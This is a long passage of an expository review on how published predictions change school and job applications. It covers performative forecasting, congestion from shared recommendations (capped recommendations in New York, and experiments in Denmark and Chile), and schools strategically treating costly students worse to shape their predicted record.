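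The effect came mainly from wrong predictions. Borrowers whose questionnaire suggested they were inclined to repay gave back 13.73 units without a prediction and 9.49 after an unfavourable one. Those who seemed less inclined gave back 9.41 without a prediction and 12.46 after a favourable one. Correct predictions made no significant difference. As a result, the model's measured accuracy was 19.4% higher when borrowers knew their scores, although the model was the same.

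The split into right and wrong predictions is rough, because it relies on one survey question that matched behaviour in only 63% of cases without a prediction. Asking everyone to respond to both predictions may also have drawn attention to the contrast. Students have less control over their exam scores than people have over how much they repay, so the effect on exam results is probably smaller. It could still add to c, the gap that enrolment can cause, because a student who loses the lottery for A and goes to B arrives knowing that the software predicted a worse result there.

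### Paying forecasters for accuracy

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for accuracy so that their expected reward is highest when they report what they actually believe. The usual proof of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the result. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public.

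Suppose a student's chance of graduating is 36% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. Only a forecast of 60% matches the chance it produces, because 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.6. Its expected squared error is 0.240. If the forecaster publishes 80% instead, the chance rises to 68% and the expected error falls to 0.232. The forecast is now 12 points too high, but this adds less error than the more predictable result removes. A forecaster paid for low squared error should therefore publish 80%.

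Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the highest-scoring forecast isn't honest, even though exactly one honest forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In simulations with five possible results and 948 randomly generated responses to forecasts, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

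With only two possible results, such as graduating or not, a suitable reward rule can make the error as small as we like, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the result. But the rewards become very uneven. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible results, no rule can make the error as small as we like.

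Honest forecasts can also differ greatly. In another example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. If the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to the latest true probability, a forecast that starts below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts to 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same expected score, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the bank is likely to survive.

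Ordinary retraining avoids the incentive to exaggerate because it fits each new model to data that already exist. When it converges, it produces honest forecasts, but the starting point determines which ones. The incentive could return if a company tried several predictors in different cities and kept the one with the lowest error, because that would favour the predictor that made students' results easiest to predict.

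### When accurate forecasts earn trust

In the models so far, trust is fixed. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, let people trust a forecast more when it has been right. Each person compares how probable the forecast made other people's behaviour with how probable their own expectations made it:

new θ = θF / (θF + (1 − θ)E),

where F is the probability under the forecast and E the probability under the person's own expectations. If θ = 0.5, F = 0.8 and E = 0.4, trust rises to 0.67.

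Each person in the model can pay to help prevent a disaster. If too few pay, everyone may lose what they have. Paying is worthwhile only if exactly one more contributor is needed. People see a public forecast of who else will contribute.

Suppose a group of 20 needs 10 contributors and everyone trusts the forecast completely. If it predicts 12 contributors, nobody thinks their own payment is needed, so nobody pays. If it predicts 7, one more payment wouldn't be enough, so nobody pays either. The retrained forecast then predicts no contributors and is right from then on. Only an initial forecast of exactly 10 keeps the group safe, and the chance of that is 1 in 21 if every number from 0 to 20 is equally likely at the start.

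Góis and colleagues prove more generally that, with full trust and everyone in one group, the probability that retraining for accuracy ends with no contributors approaches 1 as the group grows. The loss can be large. If each person has 1 unit, a contribution is 0.2 units and an unprevented disaster strikes with probability 0.4, people keep 0.9 units on average with ten contributors and 0.6 with none, although the forecast is perfectly accurate in both cases.

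The theorem doesn't cover changing trust, but simulations with 20 people in a network do. Unless the group needed very few contributors, a forecaster trained for accuracy again produced very little cooperation. One trained for people's welfare raised welfare more but made less accurate forecasts. It couldn't mislead people freely, because each error lowered their trust and therefore its influence. In a network of three people, the best strategy for welfare was to repeatedly let trust fall and then rebuild it.

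School choice differs from this dilemma because nobody benefits from a school without attending it, whereas someone who skips the payment still enjoys the protection that others paid for. Suppose a new programme needs 15 students to open, and applicants want to join if they expect it to open. A forecast of 20 students then encourages them instead of making them feel unnecessary, so the near-certain collapse in the theorem doesn't carry over. A forecast of zero would still come true, however, and families who saw this happen would have more reason to believe the same forecast next year.

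## How shared predictions defeat themselves through congestion

Applicants who believe a forecast that a new programme will attract nobody can make it come true by not applying. They can also make a forecast false by crowding into a programme where a place is predicted to be easy to get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a programme has 100 places and that 90 applicants list it first in a normal year. Everyone gets in, so software using data from past years predicts that new applicants are almost certain to get a place. This would be right if only one more student acted on it. But if 300 more students see the forecast and 20% of them put the programme first, 150 applicants compete for 100 places, and each has a 67% chance in a lottery. If half of the 300 put it first, the chance drops to 42%.

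### Rejection and crowding

Congestion can make two forecasts wrong. If the number of places is fixed, the school turns extra applicants away and the forecast of admission fails (called "rejection" here). If the school takes everyone, classes grow, teachers have less time for each student, and results may fall below the forecast (called "crowding" here).

Crowding lowers a school's results, so the next prediction falls and applicants go elsewhere. Rejecting applicants may not have this effect. A rejected applicant produces no result at the school, so its results can look as good as before and attract just as many applicants the next year.

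Crowding can therefore make two equal schools swap places. In the earlier illustration of schools that drift apart, extra students improved a school's results. If they harm them instead, the formula for next year's gap only changes sign:

d′ = −c · tanh(θkd/2).

With the same values (c = 10, k = 0.4 and a first lead of 2 points), the gap is the same size each year as before, but the lead alternates between the schools. At θ = 0.4, the swings die out. At θ = 0.6, they grow until the schools take turns leading by 6.6 points, and most applicants follow each prediction to the school that is about to be overcrowded.

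Averaging the last three years of results only delayed the drift in the earlier illustration. It works better in this example because good and bad years partly cancel, and the swings die out at every level of trust.

The evidence on rejection is much better than the evidence on crowding. The studies in New York, Denmark and Chile measure or simulate who gets a place or a job, but they don't show whether teaching gets worse when a school fills up because of advice.

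### Recommending every suitable program in New York

New York City gives its estimates of admission chances as labels, with "High" meaning at least 99% and "Low" meaning less than 1%. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* examines what would happen if the city used these labels to recommend good schools to students who rarely apply to them.

The researchers counted a school as high-performing if at least 95% of its students graduated within four years and it passed thresholds for college readiness and safety. These measures are averages for whole schools, so they measure neither value added nor how well a particular applicant would do. The recommendations covered 56 programs and were meant for students at 240 middle schools that send few pupils to high-performing schools. A student qualified for a program if their chance was High and they lived within 45 minutes of it.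 About 11,500 students qualified for at least one program, and 88% of them were eligible for free or reduced-price school lunches, compared with 73% across the city.

The simplest policy recommends every program to every student who qualifies for it. To simulate this, the researchers took the lists that students submitted in 2024–25, assumed that a certain share of qualifying students would add one randomly chosen recommended program at the top, and reran the city's assignment procedure. When 20% of these students added a program, the acceptance rate for applicants with a High chance fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programs. When 50% did, this happened at 15 programs.

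Personal recommendations were still much safer than the lists used in earlier projects, which recommended the same schools to everyone at a middle school. In a simulation of that approach, most programs rejected more than half of their applicants, even when only 20% of students followed the advice.

Students with the fewest alternatives lost the most. At 20% adoption, students who qualified for five or more programs got into the recommended one 91.3% of the time, while those who qualified for only one got in 51.6% of the time. Geography explains the difference, because Bronx Latin was the only eligible school in the Bronx and 1,304 students qualified for nothing else. They all received the same recommendation, so they competed with each other.

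The paper also cites simulations by Peng and colleagues, who worked out how each New York student could have applied to a better program. Each change would have helped a student who made it alone, but when many students made their changes at once, many ended up unmatched.

### Capping the number of recommendations

The researchers' solution is to limit how many students receive a recommendation for each program. The method has four steps:

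1. Set each program's cap at the number of students who qualify for it, so that at first there is no real limit.
2. Distribute recommendations to last year's applicants within the caps, assume that a certain share follow them, and simulate the match.
3. Lower the cap of any program whose acceptance rate for High applicants falls below a target. Repeat the simulation until every program meets the target.
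4. Use the final caps for this year's applicants, and spread the recommendations over as many students as possible.

In practice, the software can also raise a cap again, because each simulated match involves some randomness. A full run for the 56 programs took about 24 hours.

The invented program has 100 places, so a target admission rate of 95% would allow 105 applicants, 15 more than usual. If 20% of students follow a recommendation, the cap is 75 recommended students.

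In the last step, the software takes the square root of the number of recommendations each student gets and chooses the recommendations that make the sum of these roots as large as possible. Two recommendations for one student add 1.41 to the sum, while one each for two students add 2. The software therefore gives as many students as possible a first recommendation before it gives anyone a second, which makes sense because a student can attend only one school.

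The table shows the simulated results with 20% of students following the advice and a target of 80%.

| Policy | Recommendations | Students who got at least one | Acceptance rate of those who followed one | Students placed in a recommended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps and even spread | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

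Without caps, about 2,280 students follow a recommendation, and nearly 700 of them don't get in. With caps and an even spread, the city makes 10,000 fewer recommendations. About 1,960 students follow one and a little over 200 of them don't get in, so the city places about 150 more students.

The even spread matters most where there are few good schools. Twenty-five students from areas where Bronx Latin was the only option got a place there, compared with 9 under caps alone. Citywide, the acceptance rate for students with one option rose from 51.6% to 76.2%. That is still below the 80% target because the target applies to all of a program's High applicants together, not to each group of students.

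With a target of 80%, the method provably achieves at least 80% of the highest expected number of placements that any safe set of caps allows. The proof assumes, among other things, that raising one program's cap never increases congestion at another.

The caps protect applicants with a High chance, but not other applicants. When a recommended student gets into a full program, an applicant with lower priority loses that place. The researchers accept this displacement as a policy choice, and their method allows a different target. A city that wanted to protect applicants with a medium chance would have to make fewer recommendations.

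### A trial with 1,266 applicants

The city tried the method in autumn 2025. The researchers deliberately kept the trial small, using 15 programs at 12 schools. They set the caps so that at least 95% of applicants with a High chance of admission would get in even if 40% of students followed the advice. They randomly assigned middle schools to have all, half or none of their qualifying students receive recommendations, which gave 444 treated applicants and 822 controls. Parents of treated applicants got emails listing nearby high-performing programs where their child had a High chance. Control families could look up the same facts but got no list. To make the groups comparable, the researchers worked out which programs the software would have recommended to each control applicant.

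Of the treated applicants, 16.4% listed a recommended program, compared with 10.5% of the controls (p = 0.011), and 5.6% were placed in one, compared with 3.3% of the controls (p = 0.071). If the emails had no effect, a difference in placements at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the emails changed where students ended up is only suggestive.

No recommended program rejected a treated applicant, but this was a weak test. Most treated applicants who listed a recommended program got into a school they had ranked higher, so only 25 were considered for a recommended program. All 25 got in, which would happen about 7% of the time even if the true rejection rate were 10%. The emails also led to only about ten extra placements, spread over 15 programs. At this scale, recommendations without caps would probably have caused no visible congestion either. The trial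 shows that personal recommendations can change applications, but the evidence for the caps still comes from the simulations.

Families responded much less than the caps allowed for. The simulations assumed that everyone who followed the advice would put the recommended program first. In the trial, fewer than a quarter of the treated students who listed a recommended program put one first. In the survey after the trial, the most common reason for leaving a recommended program off the list was that its subject didn't match the student's interests.

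Overestimating how many students will follow the advice leaves places empty. Assuming 40% will follow it gives the invented program a cap of 37, but if only 5% do, the program gains two students and still has eight empty places. Underestimating the response misleads students about their chances of admission. Assuming 20% will follow the advice gives a cap of 75, but if 40% do, the program gets 120 applicants and its acceptance rate falls to 83%. Emails are easy to ignore, so recommendations inside the application website could get a stronger response than the emails in this trial did.

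Changes from year to year add further uncertainty. The simulator, built for 2024–25, reproduced 98.2% of that year's match but only 88.6% of the next year's. Recalculating the caps with the newer applications reduced them to zero at 4 of the 15 programs, which had become so popular that they would have missed the 95% target even with no recommendations.

The scheme could still be larger. With caps that would be safe even if every student followed the advice, the simulation placed 873 of 4,982 qualifying students in the 15 programs. In reality, 42 went there that year. The researchers calculated that placing more than 873 would take places from other students with a High chance, unless the schools added seats.

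### Why old admission decisions are a poor guide

Dong, Garg and Dean, in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, explain why forecasts of admission are fragile even without recommendations. A standard machine-learning model scores each applicant separately against a fixed threshold. But a school with limited places compares applicants with each other, so an identical applicant can be admitted one year and rejected the next under the same rules.

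Two measures describe how one new applicant can affect existing decisions. Instability is the largest number of those decisions that can change. Variability is the number of different admitted students who could lose their place, depending on who the new applicant is.

Suppose a school admits the students with the highest grades. A strong newcomer always pushes out the admitted student with the lowest grades, so instability and variability both equal 1. If the school fills half its places by English scores and half by maths scores, the student pushed out depends on whether the newcomer is good at English or maths. Variability is then 2, while instability is still 1.

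Some rules are much less stable. A music school might want equal numbers of violinists and cellists but have already admitted every cellist who applied. If another cellist applies, three existing decisions can change, because the school can admit that cellist and a violinist it had rejected, and drop two bassists to make room.

Dong and colleagues prove that instability can't be zero at a school that fills a fixed number of places. A model with a fixed threshold therefore can't fully represent such a school, while a model that ranks all applicants and takes the top ones can, but only if the school uses a single ranking.

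Researchers tested this with 199 New York programs. For each program, they trained a model on the 2021 applicants, then gradually replaced some of those applicants with people from 2022 while keeping the admission rules the same. The models' accuracy hardly changed at programs with a single ranking, but it fell at programs with several separate rankings, such as one for each grade level. It fell even for the 2021 applicants in the training data, because they now faced different competitors.

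New York's official tool avoids this problem by simulating the schools' rules. That works only where the rules are public and exact. An employer who judges applications by overall impression has no such rules, so a job recommender has to learn from past decisions. It will be less reliable when its own advice changes who applies.

### What happened when many people got advice

A Danish experiment with unemployed workers gives the clearest field evidence of congestion. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) covers about 92,000 people who had to use the public employment service's website every week. Some saw how many jobs were open in the occupations they had chosen, others saw suggestions for new occupations, and a third group saw both. The suggestions were based on where unemployed people from the same occupations had found work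 between 2013 and 2016, much as a school prediction is based on earlier students.

The researchers gave advice to different shares of people in different regions. In regions where less than 50% got advice, either kind raised working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year, compared with people who got none. IZA World of Labor's *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, a short summary by the same researchers, gives the gain as "more than 5%". The gain disappeared in regions where over 75% got advice.

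Records of job applications suggest this happened because, in regions where advice was widespread, the people who received it applied for the same occupations and competed with each other. People without advice didn't lose, and may even have gained a little, because some of their competitors had applied elsewhere. In New York's simulations, by contrast, displacement also hurt some people who had received no recommendation.

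Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to those who benefit most from it. Suggestions for new occupations mainly helped people who were looking in occupations with poor prospects, while information about open jobs helped those already looking in the right place.

Results from Chile are more encouraging. *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025) reports on a school-choice experiment with 379,460 applicants. In some local areas, applicants received personal reports by email and WhatsApp that listed schools within 2 km and the chance of getting into each. Fewer children in these areas ended up without a school, and there was no evidence of harmful congestion. A separate small trial had only modestly overstated the reduction in the risk of going without a school. *College Application Mistakes and the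 Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2025) found that in university admissions, personal information still raised admission rates among initially unmatched students when the programme grew.

The purpose of the advice probably explains much of the difference. The Chilean reports helped families avoid being left without a school, often possible by adding a school with empty places to their applications. Everyone can follow such advice at once, whereas families advised to apply to the best schools compete for scarce places. Icaran Sagaceta's (2020) simulation of the Chilean system in *Worthwhile or not?* fits this explanation. When students accepted an average of one suggested school each, the share without a place fell by 1.5 percentage points, but test scores at the assigned schools hardly changed and total welfare fell slightly.

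The Chilean evidence is mixed, however. The New York researchers say that a 2026 paper by Neilson, who also worked on the large Chilean experiment, documents congestion from information and recommendation tools in Chile.

In *Perceived Ability and School Choices*, Bobba, Frisancho and Pariguana gave applicants from poorer families in Mexico City feedback about their academic performance. These applicants got into schools that suited their skills better, and more of them graduated on time. Using a model, the researchers then estimated that giving feedback to all applicants would match students to schools more efficiently overall, but that congestion would make later outcomes less equal. In the 2023 version, they warn that the students held back could include high achievers from poorer families, who are among those such a policy is supposed to help.

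Telling everyone exactly how many seats are available may not solve the problem either. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) shows that full transparency about this number is not the best policy in a theoretical model of a large market with deferred acceptance.

### Combining predicted performance with the chance of admission

An applicant deciding which schools to apply to needs to know the chance of admission as well as the predicted performance. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to combine the two for job seekers.

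Let U be the value of a job, V the value of continuing to search, and p the chance of being hired. Applying costs k, and a rejection costs a further R in disappointment. If we express all of these in the same units, an application is worthwhile when

p(U − V) > k + (1 − p)R.

The left side is the expected gain, and the right side is the expected loss. We can apply this to schools by treating the predicted result as the value of a place. Suppose an applicant is sure of a place at a school where they would score 70, applying elsewhere is equivalent to losing 1 point, and a rejection is equivalent to losing another 2.

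| School | Predicted result | Chance of admission | Expected gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10% | −0.8 |
| B | 80 | 60% | 4.2 |
| C | 72 | 99% | 1.0 |

B comes first only when the ranking combines predicted result with admission chance. Ranking by predicted result alone puts A first, although A isn't worth an application, and ranking by admission chance alone puts C first, although C is hardly better than the school the applicant already has.

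The full model also includes personal tastes that the software can't observe. The value of showing someone a job then depends on the chance that they apply, the chance that they are hired if they do, and how much they would gain on average. A recommender that copies past applications captures only part of this value, because an application shows only that the applicant thought the job was worth trying.

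Bied and colleagues tested job recommendations in two experiments with the French public employment service. Job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their preferences with their chances of being hired than to those based on only one. In the second experiment, algorithms closer to the combined ranking got more clicks and applications than the original algorithms. An algorithm that predicted applications did almost as well as the one designed to approximate the ideal ranking, so in this case what people applied for differed fairly little from what benefited them.

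For schools, the chance of admission matters mainly when families decide which schools to visit and list. Under deferred acceptance, an applicant who has decided to list A, B and C should rank them in order of preference. An applicant who prefers A to B could lose a place at A if software moved B above it. Under the Boston mechanism, the chance of admission also matters when ranking the schools.

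The combined ranking still fails if everyone gets the same advice. If many applicants follow the recommendation for B and the chance of admission drops from 60% to 20%, an application to B is worth −0.6 points and C becomes the better choice. The software therefore needs to use the chance of admission after applicants have responded to its advice, which is lower than last year's. The model by Bied and colleagues leaves out competition between job seekers. They note that including it would require planning all recommendations together and limiting how often the system recommends each job, as New York's caps do for school programs.

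## How institutions respond when their record decides who applies

Schools' results can change through luck, enrolment or crowding, but a school can also change them on purpose. It can give students who are expensive to teach slightly worse results so that the software recommends other schools to similar applicants. Ionescu and colleagues call this an adversarial interaction attack (just "attack" below), and they call a system interaction-proof if no institution can gain from such an attack.

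People who attack ordinary recommender systems usually create fake accounts and fake ratings. A school can't invent students, because public records show who attended. To distort its record, it has to treat real students worse and accept their lower results. A school with few places may also want to rank lower with some applicants so that others fill those places, whereas a seller usually wants to rank higher with everyone.

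### When a worse result pays for the school

In the 2023 model, two schools have one place each, and a school can give its student any result o between 0 and 1. The school's payoff is o if the student needs no special help. Special help uses up three-quarters of the result's value, so the payoff for a student who needs it is o/4. Both payoffs are highest when o = 1, so a school that considers only this year helps every student fully.

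An attack of size l gives costly students a result of 1 − l, while cheap students still get 1. Suppose one student of each kind arrives every year, A has a costly student this year, and B helps everyone fully. A's immediate loss from attacking is l/4. From next year on, A has the worse record with costly students, and its chance of getting a costly student falls from 1/2 to 1/2 − T/4, where T = θ(2α − 1) is the product of trust and accuracy calculated earlier.

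Each later year then brings a gain and a loss. With probability T/4, A gets a cheap student in place of a costly one, which is worth 1 − (1 − l)/4, or (3 + l)/4. But A would have had a costly student half the time anyway, and the attack lowers its payoff from that student by l/4. On average, A's yearly gain is

T(3 + l)/16 − l/8.

Discounted, all later years together count δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ) times as much as this year. The attack pays if this multiple of the yearly gain is larger than the immediate cost of l/4. Rearranging gives

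T > 2l(2 − δ)/(δ(3 + l)).

With full trust and perfect accuracy, T = 1, and the condition becomes

δ > (2/3) · 2l/(1 + l).

A full attack (l = 1) then needs δ above 2/3, and a half-size attack needs δ above 0.44. The table shows the lowest T at which attacks of different sizes are worthwhile.

| Size of attack l | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
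| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 1 | never pays | 0.93 | 0.61 |

At δ = 0.9, a half-size attack is worthwhile if applicants' trust is θ = 0.5 and the recommendations they see have an accuracy above 0.85. A full attack can't be worthwhile at that level of trust, because T is at most 0.5 even with perfect accuracy.

Very small attacks benefit the attacker at almost any level of trust. The attacker gives up less as l shrinks, but the effect on applicants stays the same because the recommended ranking depends only on which school's last result was higher.

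If θ is a weight instead, as in the 2021 simulation, tiny gaps change few applicants' choices. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the gap between applicants' own ratings of A and B has a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. With δ = 0.9 and accurate predictions, the smallest attacks benefit A only if θ is above about 0.09. This threshold is still low, and A's best attack is much larger than in the 2023 model. At θ = 0.5, A would lower costly students' results by about 24 points, whereas in the 2023 model it would choose the smallest drop that changes the ranking.

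### Which markets give schools a reason to attack

Ionescu and colleagues prove seven theorems about this market. The first four assume full trust and perfect accuracy and differ in which students arrive each year.

| Theorem | New students each year | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cheap, one costly | Yes, at any size, if δ is above 2/3 |
| 2 | Only costly students | No |
| 3 | Two or more, all an equal net cost to the school | No |
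| 4 | One, who is a net cost to the school | Yes, if δ is high enough |

If two costly students arrive every year, each school gets one whatever its record, so an attack only lowers this year's payoff. If only one arrives, a school that attacks drives away all its future students, and even a costly student is worth 0.25 to it. So neither school has a reason to attack in either case. The same holds in Theorem 3, where the schools would prefer to have no students but can't avoid getting one.

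In Theorem 4, a school can avoid all later students by refusing to help a current one. Suppose each student it takes lowers its payoff by 1.75 points if it helps fully and by 2 points if it doesn't help at all. Refusing to help loses the school an extra 0.25 points now, but every later student goes to the other school. The school gains overall if its discount factor δ is above 0.22.

Refugee placement, where trust is complete, could resemble this last case if a town regards every new arrival as a burden. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that towns might postpone hiring refugees who are hard to integrate, so that the software sends similar people elsewhere. But employers make most hiring decisions and have little reason to care where the next refugees go, so a town has less control over its record than the model assumes.

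A school's payoff from attacking rises with applicants' trust in the predictions and with the predictions' accuracy (Theorem 6). If applicants ignore the predictions or the predictions are random, a school does best by giving full help, whatever the other school does (Theorem 7). Improving the software can therefore give a school a reason to attack that it didn't have before.

The results also depend on how much effort a school must put into the students who need help. In the example from the first section, raising a student's score from 80 to 100 takes effort equivalent to 5 points. If the other kind of student scores 100 without help, a school that helps those who need it averages (95 + 100)/2 = 97.5 points a year. If it withholds the help, it gets students who need it only a quarter of the time under full trust, but it averages only 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The attack fails however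 patient the school is, because a student who needs help is worth nearly as much to the school as one who doesn't.

### How both schools end up worse off

By Theorem 5, if δ is above 0.8, the other school's best reply to an attack is an attack one step larger, where a step is the smallest change in results that a school can make. Matching the attack would only restore the tie, but going one step further puts the school's result just below its rival's, which sends most costly students to the rival.

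Suppose A starts with a tiny attack under full trust. A then gets the costly student a quarter of the time, and its average yearly payoff rises from 0.625 to about 0.81, while B's falls to about 0.44. B responds by lowering its own results slightly below A's, and the two schools swap positions. This continues until neither school gives costly students any help.

At that point, both schools again get a costly student half the time and average 0.5 a year, a fifth less than when they started. Costly students now get 0 instead of 1, and cheap students are unaffected. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither school gains by changing its behaviour alone. If A went back to full help, it would attract most of the costly students and average only about 0.44.

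Less patient schools might not keep withholding help from costly students. If δ is between 2/3 and 0.8, a school still gains from a first attack, but once both schools have stopped helping costly students, a school gains by resuming full help. For that school, the payoff of 0.25 from this year's student outweighs the loss from the extra costly students it will attract later.

### What happened in the simulation

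In the 2021 simulation, every school can bring any student up to the top level of 5, but by default each level of help subtracts 0.95 points from the student's worth to the school. A student who enters at level 3 is therefore worth 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 points, and one who enters at level 0 is worth 5 − 4.75 = 0.25. When there are as many students as places, an attacking school aims to attract roughly the half of the students who need the least help and gives the others worse results.

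The default attack is 4% of the scale, so a targeted student leaves at 4.8 instead of 5. The savings from giving less help offset 95% of this drop, so the school loses only 0.01 points per targeted student. If the attack brings in a level-3 student instead of a level-0 one, the school gains 2.85 points. Because the loss is so small compared with the possible gain, it isn't surprising that attacks often benefit the school.

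Ionescu and colleagues compared one school's total payoff over 100 years with and without the attack, while all the other schools helped everyone fully. Where the table doesn't mention trust or noise, the predictions are almost free of noise.

| Market | Effect of attacking on the school's payoff |
|---|---|
| One student per place, deferred acceptance | Rises by a little over 50% |
| Four students per place, Boston mechanism | More than doubles |
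| Students choose in order of entry level | No gain |
| Four places per student, students worth having | No change |
| Four places per student, students a net cost | Rises significantly |
| Random serial dictatorship or Boston, 10% noise, θ = 0.5 | No significant gain |
| Any of the mechanisms, 30% noise, θ = 0.5 | No significant gain |

In the first two rows, a lottery decides which applicants have priority. When students choose in order of entry level instead, the weakest choose last and take whatever places remain, so discouraging them hardly changes where they go. The attack can also put off strong applicants, because they consider the school's overall average as well as their own prediction.

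When there are four places per student and each student is worth having, schools want everyone they can get and don't treat anyone worse. If every student is instead a net loss to the school, an attacking school treats all of them worse, and most applicants then rank it last.

The two rows with noise may be too reassuring. At 10% noise, each prediction can be off by up to 0.5 points, so a drop of 0.2 is easy to miss, and the attacking school still has the higher prediction about a third of the time. But an attack of 25% lowers results by 1.25 points, which is more than two such errors can hide, and the school loses only about 0.06 points per student at the default cost of help. This noise could therefore lead to larger attacks instead of preventing attacks.

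Under the default settings, a school is significantly better off from the third year of attacking. If it loses 0.5 points per level of help instead of 0.95, it gives up more by withholding help. An attack of 25% then leaves the school significantly worse off for up to three years and better off from the fifth. A full attack leaves it worse off for up to 16 years and not significantly better off until the 45th.

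In another experiment, two schools took turns choosing their best attack from 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. School A started with 25%, school B answered with 50%, and they continued until both reached 100%. As in the theorems, both ended up worse off than if neither had attacked.

By then, students' average result had fallen by 43.2%. Students who entered at level 0 left at level 0 instead of level 5, while everyone else still reached 5, so the drop equals the share of students who entered at level 0. Few real school systems have so many students who start with nothing, and the loss would be smaller with fewer of them. Schools also gained less from attacking when students' entry levels were higher or more alike.

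### How much depends on the assumptions

Each school in these models treats costly students the same way every year, whatever the other school does. Without this restriction, B could threaten to retaliate if A attacks. Two patient schools might then both keep helping, since they get 0.625 a year that way and 0.5 after a full escalation. Ionescu and colleagues consider such threats unrealistic because schools wouldn't openly discuss discriminating against students and can't easily prove what a rival has done. B could look up A's predictions for costly students and see them fall, but it couldn't tell whether A had done this deliberately. If B retaliated after every bad year, it would sometimes start the escalation by accident.

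The models also leave out inspectors, lawsuits and complaints from parents. Parents would certainly notice a full attack, but a small one could last for years. Suppose exam scores run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points among similar students, and school A lowers costly students' scores by 4 points. If each school has ten such students a year, it takes about five years of results before the gap between the schools is twice its standard error, a common minimum for treating a difference as real. Even then, an inspector can't tell whether the gap comes from an attack or from weak teaching.

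The same variation weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. A predictor that uses one past student from each school would rank A below B about 61% of the time. If we treat this roughly as an accuracy of 0.61, then T is 0.11 at θ = 0.5, which is more than the 0.03 that an attack of this size needs at δ = 0.9. Applicants respond to gaps much too small to serve as evidence against the school.

Small attacks matter mostly between schools with nearly equal results. They are powerful in the simulation because all its schools are equally capable of helping students. If school A were normally 10 points better than school B for costly students, a 4-point drop would still leave A ahead. If A were 10 points worse, the software would already be sending these students to B.

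The researchers tested trust (θ) only at 0.5 and 1, both higher than the roughly 0.37 in the pension experiment and the at most 0.14 in Recife. At these lower levels, with α = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, a school in the 2023 model still has a reason to attack, but only by up to 30% at θ = 0.37 and up to 11% at θ = 0.14.

The most doubtful assumption may be that a school acts as a single decision-maker planning for the long term. The teacher who would have to withhold help usually knows the student and gains nothing personally from a cheaper intake next year. A school would more plausibly withhold help through decisions that look administrative, such as cutting a support programme.

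### Letting schools choose their students

The attack benefits a school because schools can't choose their students. If both schools in the 2023 model could rank the students, both would put the cheap student first. Under deferred acceptance, the cheap student would then get their favourite school and the costly student would get the other. School A would have a one-half chance of getting the costly student whatever its record with such students, so it would have no reason to treat them badly. The simulation results are consistent with this, and Ionescu and colleagues suggest that designers consider letting schools state their preferences freely when predictions are accurate and trusted.

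In the two-school market, the costly student loses any real choice of school but still does well, because there is a place for everyone and they get full help. With four applicants per place, schools that rank applicants by cost would admit only the least costly quarter. The default attack in the simulation takes 0.2 points from a costly student, whereas open selection could leave that student without a place. Many cities use lotteries to prevent such selection.

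Stated preferences don't always remove the incentive either. *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets* (Bailey, 2026) studies schools that rank students honestly but deliberately make themselves less attractive to some students. In its example, students 1 and 2 apply to schools A and B, which have one place each. Student 1 prefers A and student 2 prefers B, but A prefers student 2 and B prefers student 1.

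Under deferred acceptance, student 1 goes to school A and student 2 goes to school B. Both students get their first choice, but each school would prefer the other student. If A makes a bad impression on student 1, who then ranks B first, both students apply to B. B keeps student 1, and student 2 goes to A. Both schools now have the student they wanted, and both students are at the school they originally ranked second. A couldn't have achieved this by reordering its own list of students.

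Bailey proves that a school can gain in this way whenever there is more than one stable matching. A matching is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. If there is only one stable matching, no school can gain by acting alone. The remedy works so well in the simulation because all schools rank students by the same entry level, which leaves only one stable matching. If schools differ in which students they find costly, for example because one has a unit for deaf children and another has a music programme, several stable matchings can exist and the incentive can return.

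In the lottery market, A gains at B's expense, but in Bailey's model a school that benefits from putting students off never harms another school, as long as students don't manipulate how schools see them. This removes the pressure to retaliate, but it also leaves no school with a reason to complain. Bailey developed most of the theory for schools with a single place, though he shows that putting students off can also benefit larger schools.

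Hatfield, Kojima and Narita (2016) had already shown, in *Improving schools through school choice*, that a school can end up worse off when it improves and students come to like it more. This can happen under any stable mechanism and under any mechanism that is efficient for students, including the Boston mechanism. An earlier version, *Promoting School Competition Through School Choice* (2012), reports that in large districts stable mechanisms come close to preventing this, while the Boston mechanism doesn't. Deferred acceptance with stated preferences may therefore work better in a large city than in Bailey's two-school example.

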